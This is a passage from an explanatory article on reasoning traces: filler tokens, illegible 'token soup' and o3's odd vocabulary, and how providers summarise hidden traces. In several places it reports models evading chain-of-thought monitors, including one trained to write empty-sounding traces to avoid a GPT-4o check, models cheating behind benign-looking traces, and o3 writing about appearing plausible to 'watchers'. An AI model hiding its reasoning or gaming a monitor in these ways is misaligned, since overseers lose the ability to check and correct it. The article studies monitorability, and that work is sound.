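| Model wrote blank or repeated tokens | Some, perhaps many | Dots, spaces or loops where the trace belongs |
| Model wrote no trace | None, or next to none | Empty tags, or no tags |
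| Provider withheld the trace | Some, often hundreds or more | Ordinary text |
| Parser or summariser returned nothing | Some | Ordinary text, perhaps inside the answer |

Anyone running an open-weight model can print the raw tokens to see what the trace contains. Customers of a closed model have to rely on the reasoning token count. A count of zero suggests that the model wrote no trace. A count of 5,000 means it wrote one, but the count would be the same for 5,000 dots as for 5,000 tokens of careful argument. If the summary is blank, customers can also check that they requested one. If they did, only the provider can find out why it is blank.

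### Loops and blank space

Researchers have good evidence that models repeat themselves. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* looks for loops by taking the last 64 characters of a trace and finding the nearest earlier place where they occur. The distance between the two is the likely length of one cycle. The program then follows the pattern backwards until it breaks, and reports a loop if the repeated stretch covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles, so a run of 500 dots wouldn't count. In some cases, the model reaches its limit of 32,000 tokens before closing the trace, which leaves the answer blank.

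There seems to be no first-hand published report of a leading developer's model producing a trace filled with spaces or line breaks, and anecdotes can't establish how often this happens or why. Some blank space is normal. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025), which deals with useless repetition, splits traces at double line breaks because they are common and carry very little meaning. Its classifier gave different scores to the breaks after similar sentences, and recognised repetition more easily as it built up. So there can be information about the preceding text even at a blank token.

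### How a dot can help

A dot contains no information about the answer, but it adds a position to the text, and the network runs all its layers at every position. At each dot, attention gives the layers access to the question and the activations at earlier dots. The model therefore does more computation before it answers.

However, it can't perform more steps in a row, because only the next token can take a result back to the bottom layer, and that token is a dot whatever the result was. For a network with L layers, the difference looks like this:

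| Text between question and answer | Positions available for work | Longest chain of dependent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | L |
| n dots | n + 1 | L |
| n tokens that record results | n + 1 | (n + 1) × L |

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes this as the difference between "wider" parallel computation and deeper sequential computation. To determine whether any of 50 numbers divides a larger one exactly, a model could test one number at each of 50 dots, then look for a success at the position where it answers. Dots don't help with a long run of Euclid's method, because the divisions have to happen in order.

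This limit applies only if the tokens don't depend on what the model has computed. If a model could choose between a dot and a comma, each choice could carry one bit forward. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) introduces special "abstract" tokens that replace ordinary language in the trace. If those tokens vary with the problem, they can carry intermediate results just as written digits do.

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) worked out which problems a slightly idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve when it is given blank tokens. They let the number of blanks grow as a fixed power of the input's length. To check a statement about every triple of items in a list of n, for example, the transformer can use n³ blanks, one for each triple. They proved that such transformers can solve exactly the problems in a class called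 TC⁰, those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if it has enough components working in parallel. On standard conjectures, this class excludes some fairly simple tasks, such as determining whether any route connects two points in a network. More blanks wouldn't let the transformer solve those tasks, but running the same layers repeatedly would.

### Teaching a small model to use dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that a model can learn to use dots in practice. They chose a problem that splits into parallel parts. The model sees a list of short strings of digits and has to determine whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every place. For 05, 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes, because the digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10 in both places (7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3).

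The model had four layers and 34 million parameters, and was trained from scratch on 10 million examples. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, it scored 100% with dots, but only 66%, close to guessing, when it had to answer immediately. The model could use a separate dot position to add up each pair of strings. The next layer could then look for a third string that completes the pair, and the answer position could check for any match.

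To test whether the dots held anything useful, Pfau and colleagues froze most of a trained model and retrained its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% with 60% of them.

The model needed very specific training, though. In half of its training examples, the text before the answer was dots, and in the other half it was the sums of all the pairs, written out in a fixed order. When every example had dots, the model scored about 71% on lists of 14, no better than without dots. When the written examples instead had later steps that depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning, the model failed to use dots in eight of nine runs. Quanta Magazine says the study showed that dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. That's true of these models on these problems, but the study didn't show it for reasoning models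 in general.

### Large models without special training

In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023), Kshitij Sachan reported that filler tokens did not help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, but that GPT-4 improved strongly on some tasks and not at all on others.

In 2025, however, Ryan Greenblatt reported that recent models did better on maths problems when filler or repeats of the question came before an immediate answer, even though they had not been specially trained to use them. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) also cites his later result that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require linking three facts.

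In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on nested arithmetic and multiplying four-digit numbers. Each model saw ten solved examples and had to answer without reasoning, either immediately or after the numbers from 1 to 100. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, without filler | With filler | Multiplication, without filler | With filler |
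|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

The gains for Claude Opus 4.5 are large, but several models gained nothing on one or both tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 improved by 30 points on arithmetic, but that figure is less reliable because experimenters can't insert the filler themselves through the model's interface, and the runs they could count may not be typical.

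Brauer and colleagues found gains in open-weight models too. In one task, models had to recall a number and add another to it, such as Mozart's age when he died plus 93. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 54% to about 72%, and on short chains of equations from 31% to 61%.

These experimenters mostly supplied the filler, but a model can also write it. Brauer and colleagues showed Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, examples with filler and told it not to reason in words. It wrote the filler in 71% of attempts. When it did, its accuracy on the equations was 39.2% after 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25, compared with 28.7% without filler.

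### Where the gain comes from

The filler was the same for every question, so it couldn't have revealed the answer. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, it helped only when it came after the question, as expected if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question. But the choice of filler also mattered. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped DeepSeek V3 about equally, while it scored about ten points lower when the same numbers or letters were scrambled.

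The best evidence that the model used the dots to compute its answers comes from an experiment by Brauer and colleagues on DeepSeek V3. They paired questions that added the same number to different facts. While the model was working on one question, they replaced its stored activations at the dots with those from the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The activations at the dots must therefore have contained information about the particular question.

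Brauer and colleagues also compared where intermediate values appeared inside the network. When DeepSeek V3 answered a chain of equations immediately, earlier values appeared in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. They caution that this was a visual comparison on one task, but the result fits the idea that dots widen a single pass rather than adding steps.

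This doesn't explain every gain. Baherwani and colleagues stopped Qwen3-235B's filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question. The filler still helped with multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples. The model can't have been working on the question at those positions, so the filler may have helped by changing how the model distributed its attention at other positions. Filler can also reduce accuracy. Lists of animals or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to almost zero, as the model switched from short answers to long ones.

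### What follows from a blank trace

Kimi K2.5 solves 39.2% of a set of simultaneous-equation problems when it writes 25 dots before answering, and 28.7% without them. If those rates apply, the dots made the difference in at least about a quarter of its correct answers with dots, and may have made none in the rest. A reader can't tell from the dots whether a particular correct answer depended on them, or what the model computed to reach it. A model may also have done useful processing even when its answer is wrong. When DeepSeek V3 failed to add two remembered facts, its activations often still contained both facts but not their sum.

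A row of dots can therefore help a model work out an answer, but it can't be a thought in the sense of a state whose content guides the answer, because the dots have no content. Any such content is in the model's activations.

A blank trace isn't evidence of concealment either. In these experiments, researchers inserted the filler, asked for it or trained the model to produce it. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether filler could help a model with a task that a reader wouldn't notice. They told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but reply "N/A" if the product was odd. It replied "N/A" for 44.5% of odd products with filler and 33.5% without, and its accuracy on even products didn't fall. This rule is simple, since a product is odd only if both numbers are, and filler made no significant difference with two harder rules. The model was also following the researchers' instruction, so the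 result doesn't show whether it tends to use filler this way on its own.

In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-235B to answer two maths questions in one response, with a separate trace for each. The model lost reward if GPT-4o found anything relevant to the second question in the first trace. It learned to write an empty-sounding first trace and got 96.5% of the second questions right. It probably wasn't using the first trace to reason in secret, because accuracy was the same when the researchers replaced that trace with a single random token. When they removed the trace without replacing it, accuracy fell only to 94.4%.

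## Traces in strange or unreadable language

Some traces are hard or impossible to follow. Legibility is how well a reader can follow a trace. It is separate from faithfulness, which is how accurately the trace shows how the model got its answer. A model can write fluent prose that misrepresents its reasoning, or garbled text that contains every number it used.

### Kinds of strange text

People who call a trace unreadable may have quite different things in mind:

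| Kind | Example | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped English | "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." | An OpenAI model, on a coding task |
| Mixed languages | "至少" (Chinese for "at least") in an English trace | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| An ordinary word in a special sense | "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers" | OpenAI's o3 |
| Ordinary words in no clear sense | "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" | OpenAI's o3 |
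| Unrelated words and fragments | "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" | DeepSeek-R1, on one hosting service |

Clipped English is the mildest form of strange language in traces. On long logic puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 tends to start in full sentences and later drop verbs and the spaces after commas, but a patient reader can still follow it. When a trace mixes two languages, a reader who knows both can often follow it too. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them.

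The vocabulary of o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, is harder to explain. "Watchers" seems to mean people who might read the trace or check the work. Readers don't agree on what "illusions" and "marinade" mean, though o3 uses such words often. The blogger 1a3orn (2025) reports in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* that "marinade" is 8,344 times as frequent in o3's traces on science questions as in normal human text.

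### Fourteen models on science questions

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), the best-known study of legibility, tested ten reasoning models and four non-reasoning models on graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, without the multiple-choice options. The reasoning models were DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3-235B, and six Claude models. Jose split the traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o grade each chunk for illegibility, on a scale starting at 1 for clear text.

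In one of his examples, R1 works out how many products a chemical reaction can have. The trace opens in ordinary English, which GPT-4o graded 1. A later excerpt, graded 5, reads "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", where a composer's name has apparently replaced the end of "benzyne". In the last excerpt, graded 8, R1 reaches the answer, 2, in the middle of unrelated words.

In Jose's study, every reasoning model outside the Claude family wrote some illegible traces, then returned to clear text for the answer. DeepSeek-V3, which Jose treats as R1's starting point, almost never wrote illegible text, so he thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause. Traces usually began clearly and became less legible as they went on. They were also less legible on harder questions, even after he adjusted for length. He wrote online that legibility was mostly unrelated to model size, but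 he wrote in his paper's abstract that larger models trained in the same way tended to be less legible.

Jose then ran two experiments on QwQ to test whether the unreadable text was useful. In the first, he cut each trace off where the illegibility grade reached 6 and made the model answer immediately. His online account reports 36% more wrong answers, while the abstract reports a 53% fall in accuracy. Both figures could be right, because a fall in accuracy from 40% to 19%, for example, would raise wrong answers from 60% to 81%, or about 35% more.

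In the second experiment, he drew 100 responses to each question and compared the legibility of each trace with whether its answer was right. The correlation averaged only 0.061, so QwQ was no more likely to be right, on average, when its trace was hard to read. Illegible traces did better on some questions and worse on others.

The first experiment doesn't settle whether QwQ needed the unreadable text, because the cut also removed readable reasoning. Suppose a model looking for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 writes "remainder 147, marinade, remainder 21, illusions, 21 divides 147". Cutting the trace at "marinade" also removes the second division, so the model might get the answer wrong even if the odd words had done nothing.

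A commenter on Jose's account raised this objection. Jose had repeated the experiment with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results, but he was still discarding everything after the cut. The commenter predicted that deleting only the nonsense and training the model on the cleaned traces would lower performance by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger fall for traces as strange as o3's, because it's hard to tell which of their words matter. Another commenter had QwQ answer questions using whole traces. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

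### Trouble with the server

Much of the study's evidence about R1 has not held up since. Jose had used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to the many companies that host the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Nostalgebraist (2026) reran Jose's code with a different host, collecting three responses to each of 100 questions.

| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (the rerun) |
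|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Right answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly right | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace in the rerun scored above 5. On the questions where Jose's traces had averaged 7 or more, R1 gave wrong answers 78% of the time through Targon and 48% through Novita. Both hosts seem to have rounded R1's weights to the same precision, so rounding doesn't explain the difference. Nostalgebraist calls the garbled text "token soup" because it looks almost like a random draw from the model's vocabulary. He says badly configured servers can produce it in answers as well as traces.

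*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes a second rerun, which also failed to produce garbled R1 traces. Jose told nostalgebraist that the evidence was "pretty convincing" and that his paper did not properly support some of its claims. He thought the results for Alibaba's models were less likely to depend on the host, but he wasn't confident.

Jose's models went back to clear text in their answers, which doesn't fit a faulty server very well. A fault that scrambles tokens at random should have scrambled some answers too. But answers are much shorter than traces, and the fault may have come and gone.

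None of this affects the evidence about o3, since outside hosts don't run it. But anyone who finds gibberish in an open model's trace should try another host before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Training settings that produce nonsense

Training can also produce nonsense. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) describes attempts to produce it in two small models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) that had learned to imitate R1. The experimenters trained them with GRPO on maths problems, mostly at school level, and varied the settings.

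The most effective setting was a high sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. If P(x) is the ordinary probability of token x, sampling at temperature T uses

```
P_T(x)  ∝  P(x)^(1/T)
```

At a temperature of 1.5, a token that is normally 1,000 times less likely than the most likely token becomes only 100 times less likely. The experimenters combined this temperature with a small extra reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. In several runs, the smaller model wrote more and more nonsense while its accuracy on school maths rose or held steady. When they removed the extra reward or lowered the temperature to 1.3, they saw little or no nonsense. But with a larger set of problems, the high temperature alone produced nonsense, and some remained when they later sampled at the normal temperature.

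The traces still contained the working. In one, the model subtracts a $240 trade-in from the $800 price of a phone and divides the remaining $560 by weekly earnings of $80, with scraps of computer code, Thai and Korean between the steps. Another includes the line "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees after planting". Some of the same junk tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in separate training runs. The experimenters concluded that the models had learned to ignore the junk, though they didn't test this by removing it and retraining.

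Training often includes a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far a model's token probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The experimenters also tried rewarding divergence instead. The model then often solved the problem in clear English and added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks afterwards, an easy way to earn the reward without disturbing the working. At a low sampling temperature, the traces of models trained with the same kind of reward often remained fully readable.

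Third, they limited the length of the reasoning, hoping a model would compress it into something unreadable that still worked, but this did not happen. With a budget of 50 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to write almost exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped doing useful calculations. In one problem, a runner covers 200 metres in 18 seconds and wins by 7 seconds, and the model had to work out how far ahead he finishes. It wrote "The result is 14 meters" twice and answered 14. The correct answer is 56 metres, because his rival needs 25 seconds to run the 200 metres. When the budget shrank gradually, accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text stayed generally legible.

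The experiments used small models and short training runs, with some settings that developers are unlikely to use. A commenter got a different result after training a model to forecast events, with a penalty for straying from about 1,000 tokens. The model's traces drifted into vague, barely grammatical sentences. The task was too hard for it to make much progress by reasoning, so it may have been writing filler to reach the target length.

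### Competing explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations for strange text, each with a different prediction about when it should appear or what should happen without it. All but the first explanation in the table are in 1a3orn's typology, which presents them as compatible with one another.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable training or faulty hosting | Nonsense depends on the settings and doesn't improve answers | Fits R1 on Targon and the high-temperature runs |
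| Leftovers that training once rewarded | Removing them costs little or nothing | Plausible, but the decisive test is missing |
| An efficient private shorthand | Removing it costs a lot | Weak |
| Deliberate hiding | More strange words where people are likely to be checking | Against, for "marinade" |
| A way out of a rut | Strange words come in long runs, and removing them does some harm | A few suggestive o3 traces |
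| Aimless drift | Penalising strange language costs nothing | DeepSeek found a small cost |
| Clashing habits | Strange words appear mainly on unusual combinations of problems | Little either way |

The leftover explanation follows from how outcome-based training assigns credit. If a model mistakenly repeats a word after a good step in a successful attempt, GRPO makes both the step and the repetition more likely. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and keeps wearing them. Meta reported a similar effect when it trained an open model to write code. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training, but it could increase later when some attempts succeeded despite it.

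Jose and Caleb Biddulph, who came up with the idea of "vestigial reasoning", disagree about what the term covers. Jose uses it for tokens that help by triggering further passes through the network, whatever they mean, much as dots can. Biddulph uses it for tokens that do nothing for the trained model. Removing them might still reduce accuracy, because the model has never had to answer without them. When he made a model trained to judge loan applications answer immediately, it gave the answer it was trained to give 81.3% of the time, down from 99.5%, which he attributes to confusion over the unfamiliar format.

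Biddulph suggests deleting the strange tokens or replacing them with dots, then training the model on the altered traces to get it used to them. If performance recovers after deletion, the tokens contained nothing the model needed. If it recovers only with dots, the tokens' number or position mattered but their wording didn't. This is a much better test than cutting traces short. Jose had wanted to try something similar but never got round to it.

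The shorthand explanation has worried safety researchers most, because an efficient private language would give developers a reason to accept traces that nobody can read. However, QwQ's illegible traces were no more accurate than its legible ones, and o3 can repeat the same phrase many times in a row, which is inefficient. Even abbreviations may not save tokens. DeepSeek penalised V3.2 for long traces, and the model sometimes abbreviates names in puzzles, writing "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish". But each of those abbreviations takes two tokens, while the full word takes one. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens and would have taken 89 with the full names.

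V3.2 therefore seems to be imitating the notes that people write in a hurry. Its occasional Chinese also suggests this. In one trace it writes 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). People confuse 到 and 道, which sound alike, when they type Chinese by its pronunciation, which a language model doesn't do. The length penalty may still have encouraged the clipped style, since dropping verbs saves tokens, but the style probably came from human writing.

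1a3orn points out that "marinade" was 6,943 times as frequent in o3's traces as in normal text during tests of its honesty, and 8,344 times as frequent on science questions. If o3 used strange words to hide its reasoning, they should be most common in the honesty tests. Jose thinks a hidden code is unlikely because illegible traces did no better than legible ones. That is evidence against a more efficient language but not against concealment, since a code could hide something without improving the answers. A better objection is that gibberish attracts attention, so ordinary-looking sentences would hide more.

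Different kinds of strange text in the same model may also have different causes. OpenAI later allowed the release of a few o3 traces from before the model's safety training. They already contained some of the odd vocabulary, but loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer. The loops therefore seem to come mainly from safety training, and the odd vocabulary from the earlier training on problem-solving.

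### Is the trace unreadable, or the reader unsuited?

A low legibility score may depend as much on the grader as on the trace. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that GPT-4o gave consistent grades when it reread the same traces, but that other models given the same instructions graded them differently. Traces got worse grades when they switched languages, even if the switch made sense, and when the model was confused. The least legible R1 trace in that rerun, graded 5, is tiring to read but written in ordinary English. It is a long argument about a chemical synthesis in which the model keeps changing its answer about which side of a ring a group sits on.

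Understanding these traces also takes background knowledge. Someone who has read many of o3's traces will understand "watchers" and might flag a passage that contains it, while a newcomer may find the passage meaningless. When Jose asked a Claude model to explain one of the strange passages, it couldn't.

Even o3 is poor at interpreting its own strange language. When asked what "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" meant, it treated the words as a puzzle and tried initials, word lengths and ciphers. It then began repeating the words, without remarking that its own output resembled the phrase. This suggests that the words are not a code the model can translate, though text can influence a model that can't explain it. People also find it hard to explain some of their own habits of speech.

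Researchers disagree about whom a trace should be legible to. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) list definitions based on human readers, AI judges and weak models that check a stronger model's work. They measure legibility by how much a trace helps a weaker model. They show the weaker model the opening of a trace, let it continue, and record whether it gets the right answer. They repeat this with longer openings and average the results. If the weaker model is right 20% of the time after seeing a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 80% after the whole trace, the score is 50%.

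They applied this to 84,396 traces from 12 open models, with two small models as readers. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the least repetitive traces but came eleventh for helpfulness. It may have left out steps that only a weaker reader needed. Kimi K2 Thinking came third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, and R1, about as accurate as Kimi, came third for helpfulness. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was only −0.39. The abstract's claim that the best-performing models rank lowest for helpfulness is therefore too strong.

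A trace in good English can thus be hard to use because it skips steps, while a rambling, repetitive one can be easy to learn from. This measure and GPT-4o's grades assess different things. Neither gives a reason to call token soup legible, since no reader has managed to follow it, but anyone who claims that models are becoming less legible needs to specify the reader.

### Is readable English the default?

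Claude's traces were unusually readable in Jose's study, and researchers disagree about why. One view is that outcome-based training pushes traces away from ordinary language. In a comment on 1a3orn's typology, Jose wrote that strange text results "pretty consistently unless we apply some pressure against this". Bronson Schoen, who helped write the paper that published many of o3's traces, also expects some drift in meaning, but he doesn't think models will invent a whole new language. He compares the result to notes he types on his phone, which would be unreadable to anyone else.

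Good evidence supports this view. R1-Zero mixed languages. To stop R1 from doing the same, DeepSeek rewarded it for using a higher share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. Anthropic has said that it directly rewarded the content of Claude's traces until the Claude 4.5 models. The 4.5 models still learned to imitate traces from earlier models, and during some of the training of several recent models, the program that assigned rewards accidentally received the traces.

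Other researchers think o3 is the exception. Recent open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi write traces much closer to ordinary English, even though some of them are more capable than o3 and have probably had more reinforcement learning. On this view, a model that writes clearly when reinforcement learning begins will usually keep writing clearly, and OpenAI's training happened to go wrong. Claude fits this account too, since its newer versions started by imitating readable traces.

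Supporters of this second view also object that the first is hard to disprove. If people treat strange traces as the default result of training, and readable ones as evidence that a developer must have intervened, no trace could count against the view. That's a fair criticism of how people have used the evidence, but the claim itself can be tested. A developer could train two copies of the same model on the same problems, put pressure on the trace in only one, and train both long enough for any drift to appear.

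The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that the examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning shape how it writes, and that outcome-based rewards don't directly favour clear prose. They disagree about how far the writing drifts once training no longer constrains its style. Pressure on the trace doesn't always make it clearer, since safety training seems to have made o3's loops worse.

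The cause matters because a trace can be readable without being accurate. If training rewards a trace for looking sensible, the model may learn to write sensible-looking traces without changing how it reaches its answers. Jose raises this risk, though he hopes that training models to write legibly wouldn't reduce their performance much.

### From strange text to the processing underneath

The processing behind garbled text may be less garbled than the text itself. Of the 60 R1 responses with the worst legibility grades in Jose's run, 42 were wrong and 18 were right or partly right. The model that calculated how long someone had to babysit to buy a phone kept its arithmetic coherent while switching between several scripts. Where readable steps remain, a researcher can still test whether the answer depends on them, for example by changing the $560 and checking whether the answer is still seven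 weeks.

Strange words also don't show that the model has a richer way of thinking than English allows. To support that claim, someone would have to show that the words help, that replacing them with dots or other odd words removes the benefit, and that clear English of similar length can't do as well. Jose's experiments with QwQ did not establish the first point, because on average they found no advantage for the less legible traces.

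People can also easily read emotion into this kind of text. In one trace, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", and then goes back to the task. 1a3orn suggests that the repetition might help by pushing an unproductive line of reasoning further back in the context, as a walk can help someone who is stuck. This hypothesis about what the tokens do doesn't require the model to feel anything. The remark about going insane doesn't require it either, as a person might also write that after filling a page with the same three words.

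We have to judge separately for each odd word whether it could be part of a thought, in the sense of a state whose content guides the answer. "Watchers" is a reasonable candidate, because o3 uses it in sentences about who might check its work, and replacing it with "nobody" ought to change what the model does next. If replacing "marinade" with "cupboard" changed nothing, the meaning of "marinade" would play no part in the answer, however often o3 wrote the word.

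## What a summary keeps and what it loses

People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini are unlikely to see words like "marinade" in the thinking panel, even if the model has written pages of them. The panel normally shows a summary by another model, if it shows anything. A tidy summary is therefore no evidence that the trace was tidy, and the two may differ in more than style.

### How providers make summaries

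The provider's software passes the raw trace to a second model, the summariser, which writes a shorter version for the user. In its system card for o1 (a report on the model's safety tests), OpenAI says that ChatGPT shows such summaries, and that it uses the same summariser for o1 as it did for o1-preview and o1-mini. If a provider replaces its summariser, the style of the "thinking" users see may change even though the reasoning model hasn't.

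Providers publish little else about their summarisers. Ronacher presumes that a simple model summarises closed models' traces, and that it redacts them as well as shortening them. A small model would be cheap to run, but it might have to condense mathematics that it couldn't have produced or checked.

OpenAI has hidden its reasoning models' traces since it released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. The software developer Simon Willison covered the hidden reasoning tokens in a section of *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Anthropic was more open at first, and showed users Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw traces in 2025. Later that year, Anthropic reportedly said in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that it would summarise only especially long traces, which were about 5% of the total. For Sonnet 4.5, it reportedly said that it summarised traces in a very small minority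 of cases.

Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all withholding raw traces by July 2026. Anthropic's newest models leave even the summary empty unless a customer asks for it, so in under two years the company's default went from showing the raw trace to showing a summary to showing neither. Outside researchers could read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw trace but have to work from a summary of Opus 5.5's.

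### Why not show the raw text?

Developers have several reasons to hide traces. OpenAI warns developers who use gpt-oss that raw traces can contain harmful material or a customer's private instructions. Ronacher regrets that companies hide traces, but says that those of open-weight models can be long and confusing, and that this is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see.

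Providers also have a competitive reason to withhold raw traces, since a rival could train a model to imitate them. But summaries can be training material too. *R3* (2025), a paper on reward models (models that grade other models' answers), used GPT-4.1 mini to summarise traces too long for its dataset, and counted summaries with minor omissions as acceptable for training. A provider that fears imitation therefore has a reason to make its summaries less informative, and the details it would leave out are often those a safety researcher would want.

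The least obvious reason to use a separate summariser is that the developer can make the summary presentable without training the reasoning model to tidy its trace. If customers read the raw trace, the developer will want it to be polite and free of embarrassing remarks, and could get this by rewarding the model for writing such traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reviews experiments on the effects of this kind of training. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that when training penalised bad reasoning in the trace, the model cheated while writing traces that looked benign. When McCarthy and colleagues (2025) penalised particular strings of text, the model encoded its reasoning.

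This is a good argument for a summariser, but hiding the trace from customers doesn't guarantee that the developer won't train on it, as the accidental exposure of Claude's traces to the reward program showed. And even if the developer doesn't train on it, outsiders benefit only if someone who can see the trace reads it.

### A second gap

A raw trace may misrepresent the model's computation, and a summary adds the risk of misrepresenting the trace.

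*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) provides a way to write this down. It uses X for the prompt, Z for the trace and Y for whatever a monitor is looking for, such as whether the model cheated. If S is a summary, and the summariser works only from the prompt and the trace, then

```
I(S; Y | X)  ≤  I(Z; Y | X)
```

The right-hand side is how much the trace reduces a reader's uncertainty about Y, once she knows the prompt. The left-hand side is the same quantity for the summary. Rewriting the trace can lose information about whether the model cheated, but it can't create any. The inequality can fail if the summariser is also given the final answer, because the summary may then draw on more than the trace. It might include evidence of cheating that the trace doesn't contain, or a neat derivation written to fit the answer.

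How much the second gap matters depends on the first. Suppose a planted hint influences half of a model's answers, the summariser preserves three quarters of the trace's references to it, and neither the trace nor the summary mentions a hint that had no effect. The table gives the probability that the hint influenced the answer when a reader finds no mention of it.

| How often the trace mentions an influential hint | Reader of the trace | Reader of the summary |
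|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 38% | 41% |
| 95% of the time | 5% | 22% |

The quality of summaries would matter more if traces were better evidence. A summariser does little further harm when the traces are poor evidence to begin with, but when they are very good, the same summariser makes the reader more than four times as likely to miss an influential hint.

The two gaps can also cancel out. If a trace contains a typo that the model went on to ignore, a summariser that corrects it misreports the trace but describes the computation better. A reader who has only the summary can't tell this apart from a case where the summariser has hidden a real mistake.

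### Which losses have researchers seen?

Li and colleagues warn that a summariser may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, all of which help a monitor judge how confident the model was. They add that it may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or insert unsupported claims. They didn't test any of this, and the evidence from elsewhere is patchy.

*R3* reports human ratings of its summaries' faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 3. A 3 meant that the summary captured all the core steps accurately, and a 1 meant that it left out key reasoning or introduced incorrect logic. The six average ratings run from 2.6 to 3.0, so most of the summaries must have been good. But the spread given for the lowest average is 0.8. If that is a standard deviation, it is as large as an average of 2.6 allows on this scale, which means that about a fifth of the ratings in that set were 1s and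 nearly all the rest were 3s.

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) describes a clear case of a summary leaving out dead ends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explored many candidate solutions in the 24 game, in which the player has to make 24 from four given numbers. When the researchers asked it to summarise all its attempts, its summary included only a small subset. They suggest that the model had been trained to produce a final result but never explicitly trained to report its attempts faithfully. Claude was summarising its own work, so a separate model built for summarising might do better.

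*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hidden traces of closed models are more detailed than the summaries providers return.

A summary might also change the order of a trace's contents. The order matters because, if a trace states the answer first, the derivation may have come too late to affect it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that cutting traces off at steps classed as confabulated preserved or improved the final answer more often than cutting at comparable steps in the same problem. This suggests that many of the confabulated steps came after the model had settled on its answer. An early answer doesn't prove that the rest is padding, because the model may have written down a guess and then checked it properly. The paper also reports real changes of mind partway through the traces for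 some harder tasks. But if a summary puts the derivation first and the answer last, as most people do when explaining a solution, the reader won't know that the trace stated the answer early and so won't know to check whether the derivation affected it.

| Possible change | What the reader loses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dead ends disappear | How many attempts failed, and why | Observed when Claude 3.7 Sonnet summarised its own attempts |
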